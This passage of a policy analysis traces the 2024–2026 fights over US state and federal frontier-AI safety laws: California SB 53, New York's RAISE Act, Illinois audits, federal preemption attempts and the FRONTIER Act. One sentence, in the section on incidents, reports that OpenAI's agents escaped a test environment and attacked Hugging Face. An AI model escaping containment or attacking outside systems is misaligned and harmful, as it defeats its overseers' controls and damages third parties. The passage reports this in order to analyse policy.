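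New York's RAISE Act lost similar provisions at a later stage. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, and Kathy Hochul did so before she signed the act in December 2025. The changes replaced much of the text with provisions close to California's, removed the ban, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act still requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, much faster than in California, and gives a new office in the state's financial regulator some power to write rules. It takes effect in January 2027.

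Illinois restored the audits in 2026. Its SB 315 has transparency provisions much like those of the other two states, but it also requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Bullock considers the audit provisions well designed but doubts that they will work. The act requires auditors to be competent and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it gives no agency explicit power to define either requirement. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors will therefore tend to compete by being lenient, restrained only by the possibility of a lawsuit after something goes wrong.

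Advocates thus got much less than SB 1047 would have given them, but New York and Illinois adopted substantially the same transparency duties as California. By June 2026, a draft federal bill repeated some of those duties almost word for word. An early success also seemed to help later applicants in the European study of companies seeking tariffs.

Most state AI bills fail. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine. CCIA does not always stop the bills it opposes. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

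HB 286, a Utah bill written by the Republican Doug Fiefia, met a more powerful opponent, the White House. The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in that chamber. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so the White House's opposition does not seem to have hurt him much with voters.

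### The attempts to override state laws

AI companies that disliked these laws could fight them one at a time or ask Congress to preempt them all at once. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws aimed at AI. The bill offered the states' residents almost no federal protection in exchange.

The Senate can pass budget bills of this kind by a simple majority, so Democrats alone could not block the moratorium. But Republican governors and state attorneys general objected too. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was worried about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. She agreed to a five-year version and then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The idea had more support than the margin suggests, because even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to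 remove it once he knew he had lost.

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new language in November. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". This time, supporters planned to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. State legislators, attorneys general and advocacy groups protested, and the final text that congressional leaders published in December did not include preemption.

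Four days later, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House followed with a plan for a "minimally burdensome" national law, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's (EPIC) objection that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

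The threat of litigation can be enough to make a state retreat, though EPIC may be right about the law. Colorado passed a broad act on AI and discrimination in 2024, which xAI and the Justice Department challenged in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, since businesses had wanted the 2024 act weakened ever since it passed. Still, this was the clearest retreat by a state in the period, and it happened without an act of Congress.

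### Why blocking was easier

Existing federal law leaves states free to regulate AI, so advocates who had sought change in California and New York were defending the status quo when Congress considered preempting state laws. Outside the budget process, companies needed a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, while their opponents needed to block the measure at only one of these steps. Tobacco companies had mostly sought preemption from state legislatures, where they were strong, but AI companies needed it from Congress, and state legislators were among their most active opponents.

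Advocacy groups can also recruit allies more easily to block a proposal than to pass one. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter about a later preemption proposal, has about 140 signatories. They include public-sector unions, screenwriters, dance companies, parents of children harmed online, anti-trafficking groups, opponents of oil drilling and Americans for Financial Reform, the coalition behind the consumer finance bureau. Very few work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. They would probably not agree on a federal AI law, but each had reason to oppose preemption as long as there was a state law it wanted to keep or hoped to pass.

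An alliance like this costs little money. It also does not depend on who arrived first, because many members had decades of contacts in Congress that the safety groups lacked. However, members who agree only on what to oppose are hard to bring into a negotiation.

### A draft with something in exchange

In June 2026 two House members offered a compromise, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as a discussion draft to get reactions before they introduced a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined him. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page draft.

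The draft would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish their plans for catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Violations could have brought penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have required outside audits and given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. In return, it would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

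Some critics thought the safety duties added little to what California, New York and Illinois already required. Bullock disagrees, mainly because federal agencies could write detailed rules. CAISI could license auditors, limit their conflicts of interest and set minimum standards for their work, none of which Illinois can easily do. The Commerce Department could also reject a safety plan as thin as xAI's. He also thinks the federal government may need to regulate AI much more heavily within a few years, and that it cannot build the necessary staff and expertise in a few months. His argument assumes that Commerce would take the job seriously, which he considers far from certain.

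He nevertheless thought the draft would do more harm than good, because its preemption was too broad. The sponsors said that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI. But no earlier federal law had used the words "specifically regulating", and Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its stated subject. The Supreme Court did this when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pork, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. If a state banned chatbots from having sexual conversations with children, and a company could comply only by training its model differently, a court could treat the ban as a regulation of development and block it.

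Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet passed. States have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has, and risks that emerge in the next three years might persuade them to pass stronger ones. He thought a swap limited to the three state safety laws would have been a very reasonable compromise.

### Whether safety groups should have bargained

Most of the prominent safety groups immediately opposed the draft. Brad Carson of Public First, who is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". ARI had begun advertising in Massachusetts that week, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption of state laws.

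Leicht argues in *The Flood* that the groups should have treated the draft as an offer worth discussing. He writes that its safety gains were real and that he liked it himself. In his account, the groups bet that their position would improve with time, so any deal they defeated would return in a better form. They had also bet on the broad alliance that beat the moratorium, most of whose members would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk.

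Leicht concedes that the draft would probably not have passed anyway. He worries mainly about the lesson for other politicians. A legislator who cares about severe risks but disagrees with the alliance on copyright or child safety may decide to leave AI alone after seeing what happened to Trahan. ARI's advertisements did not mention the draft's safety provisions but linked preemption to school shootings, with images of a vigil for dead children. Leicht also worries that so few organisations speak for AI safety in Washington, because if their strategy is wrong, nobody is trying another.

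The opponents explained their refusal in the coalition letter. They objected first to having to make concessions in return for safety provisions that Congress could pass on their own merits at any time. They also denied that development and deployment could be separated, writing that the only way to stop a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon is to train it not to. Critics of a California bill restricting chatbots for children had already complained that compliance would require companies to change how they trained their models.

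The letter's most practical argument against preemption was that a state attorney general with a small budget would hesitate to enforce any AI law if a company could spend years arguing in court that Congress had overridden it. Preemption could therefore protect companies even from laws that a court would eventually uphold. The letter also called preemption unnecessary because the few state safety laws had been written to match one another.

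The objection that Congress could pass the safety provisions separately is the weakest, because Congress had never done so. Olson's logic and the record of the 98 disputes suggest that a separate safety bill would have had poor odds against an organised industry. The argument about lawsuits is stronger, and Colorado's retreat supports it. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a Democratic panel, also declined to support the draft in its *STATEMENT* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's preemption. Trahan would therefore have faced heavy opposition in her own party even without ARI's advertisements.

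### What the refusal produced

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois, and does not affect general laws, rules on deployment or laws protecting minors. The bill was close to the one-for-one swap that Bullock had called reasonable.

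The bill places more duties on larger developers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model. One that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has revenue above $50 million must publish a safety plan and pass a yearly audit. A developer that reaches $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue must also give a licensed verification body ongoing access to its records. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

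Several critics changed their minds. *What They're Saying*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", and Leicht calling it worth going for. Encode and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, said the bill improved on the draft but still needed changes. A sponsor's press release naturally leaves out hostile comments, but Bullock's praise carries some weight because he had opposed the June text.

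ARI was less satisfied. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that preemption would begin immediately, while the new audit system would take years to set up. Preemption would be permanent, whereas the June draft would have covered more state laws but only for three years. ARI also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and let companies decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits outweighed its risks.

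The groups that refused to bargain in June got a better offer in July, which supports their bet that waiting would help them. The improvement may also owe something to organisations that criticised the draft while continuing to talk to its sponsors. Sponsors have little reason to redraft or narrow a proposal if they hear only refusals or meet no resistance. There is no evidence that the two sets of groups planned this division of labour.

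Leicht's fear about other politicians is harder to check, because a legislator who avoids the subject leaves no record. Trahan herself moved towards her critics' position, and the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### After the midterm elections

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published a revised outline. The revision would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, an arrangement called floor preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

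A floor would give the coalition most of what it had asked for in June but give industry little reason to support the bill. Companies wanted preemption so they could follow one set of rules, and under a floor any state could still add to them. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, saying that the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach". Somebody would also have to decide which state laws were more protective, which would probably lead to more lawsuits where the laws differ in kind.

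The stronger floor version may also be harder to pass. With 56 seats in the new Senate, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, or 11 to override a veto. In a hypothetical example, a safety group values existing law at 0, the July bill at 20 and the floor version at 40. If the July bill has a 20 per cent chance of becoming law, the floor version is the better choice only if its chance is above 10 per cent. Losing the bill's Republican co-author could easily halve its chances.

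In the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress in January, lawmakers turned to computer chips. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive led members of both parties to try to add limits on chip sales to China to the new defence bill, with support from both parties' House leaders. By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed neither preemption nor the FRONTIER Act. Congressional inaction suited the defenders of state laws even better than before, because Democrats had also gained six governorships and would hold 30.

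| Proposal | Main changes | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Attempt to replace them with voluntary codes failed; strictest duties limited to the most powerful models | Applied from August 2025 |
| EU Digital Omnibus | High-risk duties delayed; new bans on sexual imagery | In force since July 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | State regulator and perjury charges dropped | Vetoed in September 2024 |
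| California SB 53 | Audits dropped | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Ban on risky releases dropped; maximum fines cut by nine-tenths | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Adds outside audits to duties like California's | Enacted in 2026 |
| Ten-year federal moratorium | Five-year compromise collapsed | Struck by the Senate, 99 to 1, in July 2025 |
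| Preemption in the 2025 defence bill | None that saved it | Left out in December 2025 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Preemption narrowed, but its three-year limit removed | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive | Not passed |

### Rules that companies supported

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

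The White House could respond to public alarm without asking Congress for a law, and the companies could argue that a law was unnecessary. Safety groups gained little. They can criticise a company that breaks its promise, and a company that has publicly accepted an auditor will find it awkward to tell Congress that audits are unworkable. But the weakness that Bullock saw in Illinois is greater here, because no law specifies what the auditor must check.

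Leading AI companies also backed bills on outside audits in California, where Wiener had dropped audits from SB 53 the year before. This is a change in what the industry will accept, and safety groups gain if the bills produce independent audits. The companies could also benefit. A large developer that faces an audit in Illinois would pay little more for one in California if the same report satisfied both states. A company that supports a bill early can also influence who qualifies as an auditor, who pays, and what happens when an audit goes badly, and these terms will largely determine whether the public benefits.

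### Advocacy, incidents and divided companies

Events outside advocacy groups' control had a large effect on AI policy in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The White House had mostly dismissed warnings about severe risks until then, but in early June it set up voluntary government reviews of new models. On 12 June it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Safety groups had been making their case for years, so their arguments alone cannot explain a change that came so soon after Mythos.

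Mythos also helps to explain the June draft. Obernolte had failed for months to find a Democratic partner, and Lori Trahan wrote that Mythos's abilities had persuaded her to take part. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When the FRONTIER Act appeared days after the attack became public, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited the escape in a statement from Trahan's office. The attack probably won the bill attention and support, but it came too late to account for most of the redrafting.

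The clause on emergency orders seems to stem more from the withdrawal of Fable. The government had acted against Anthropic without a hearing or a law written for the purpose. The FRONTIER Act would give the government clear power to suspend a model, but would also require written findings, time limits and a chance to contest the order. It would bar federal officials from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would therefore protect developers from sudden government action and give safety advocates a way to stop a dangerous release.

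The effect of advocacy is easier to see in the wording of the bills than in their timing. Groups had helped write and pass California's SB 53 before any of the 2026 incidents, and when members of Congress suddenly wanted a safety bill, they copied much of its text. Baumgartner and Jones's account of policy change predicts that groups with a draft ready when attention arrives will have this advantage. The opposition to preemption also had an effect, since the sponsors narrowed that clause after seven weeks of objections. The change to a floor in November is harder to credit to the groups, because it followed an election that gave Trahan's party both houses.

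A comparison over time supports the same conclusion. Before 2026, advocates in California and New York won disclosure and incident reporting requirements but no audits. After Mythos, bipartisan federal proposals included audits and emergency powers. Other factors may have contributed to this change, because election spending on AI was growing over the same months and legislators could learn from the earlier laws. By December, the incidents had still not led to a binding federal statute.

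Splits among companies had a smaller and less consistent effect. SB 1047 failed despite Anthropic's qualified support. SB 53 became law with Anthropic's endorsement, but that bill was also much weaker and had the support of the governor's own experts. A supportive company can make it harder for others to claim that a rule is impossible to follow. The companies had more reason to agree on preemption, since a single national standard would simplify compliance for all of them, but they still failed to get it from Congress.
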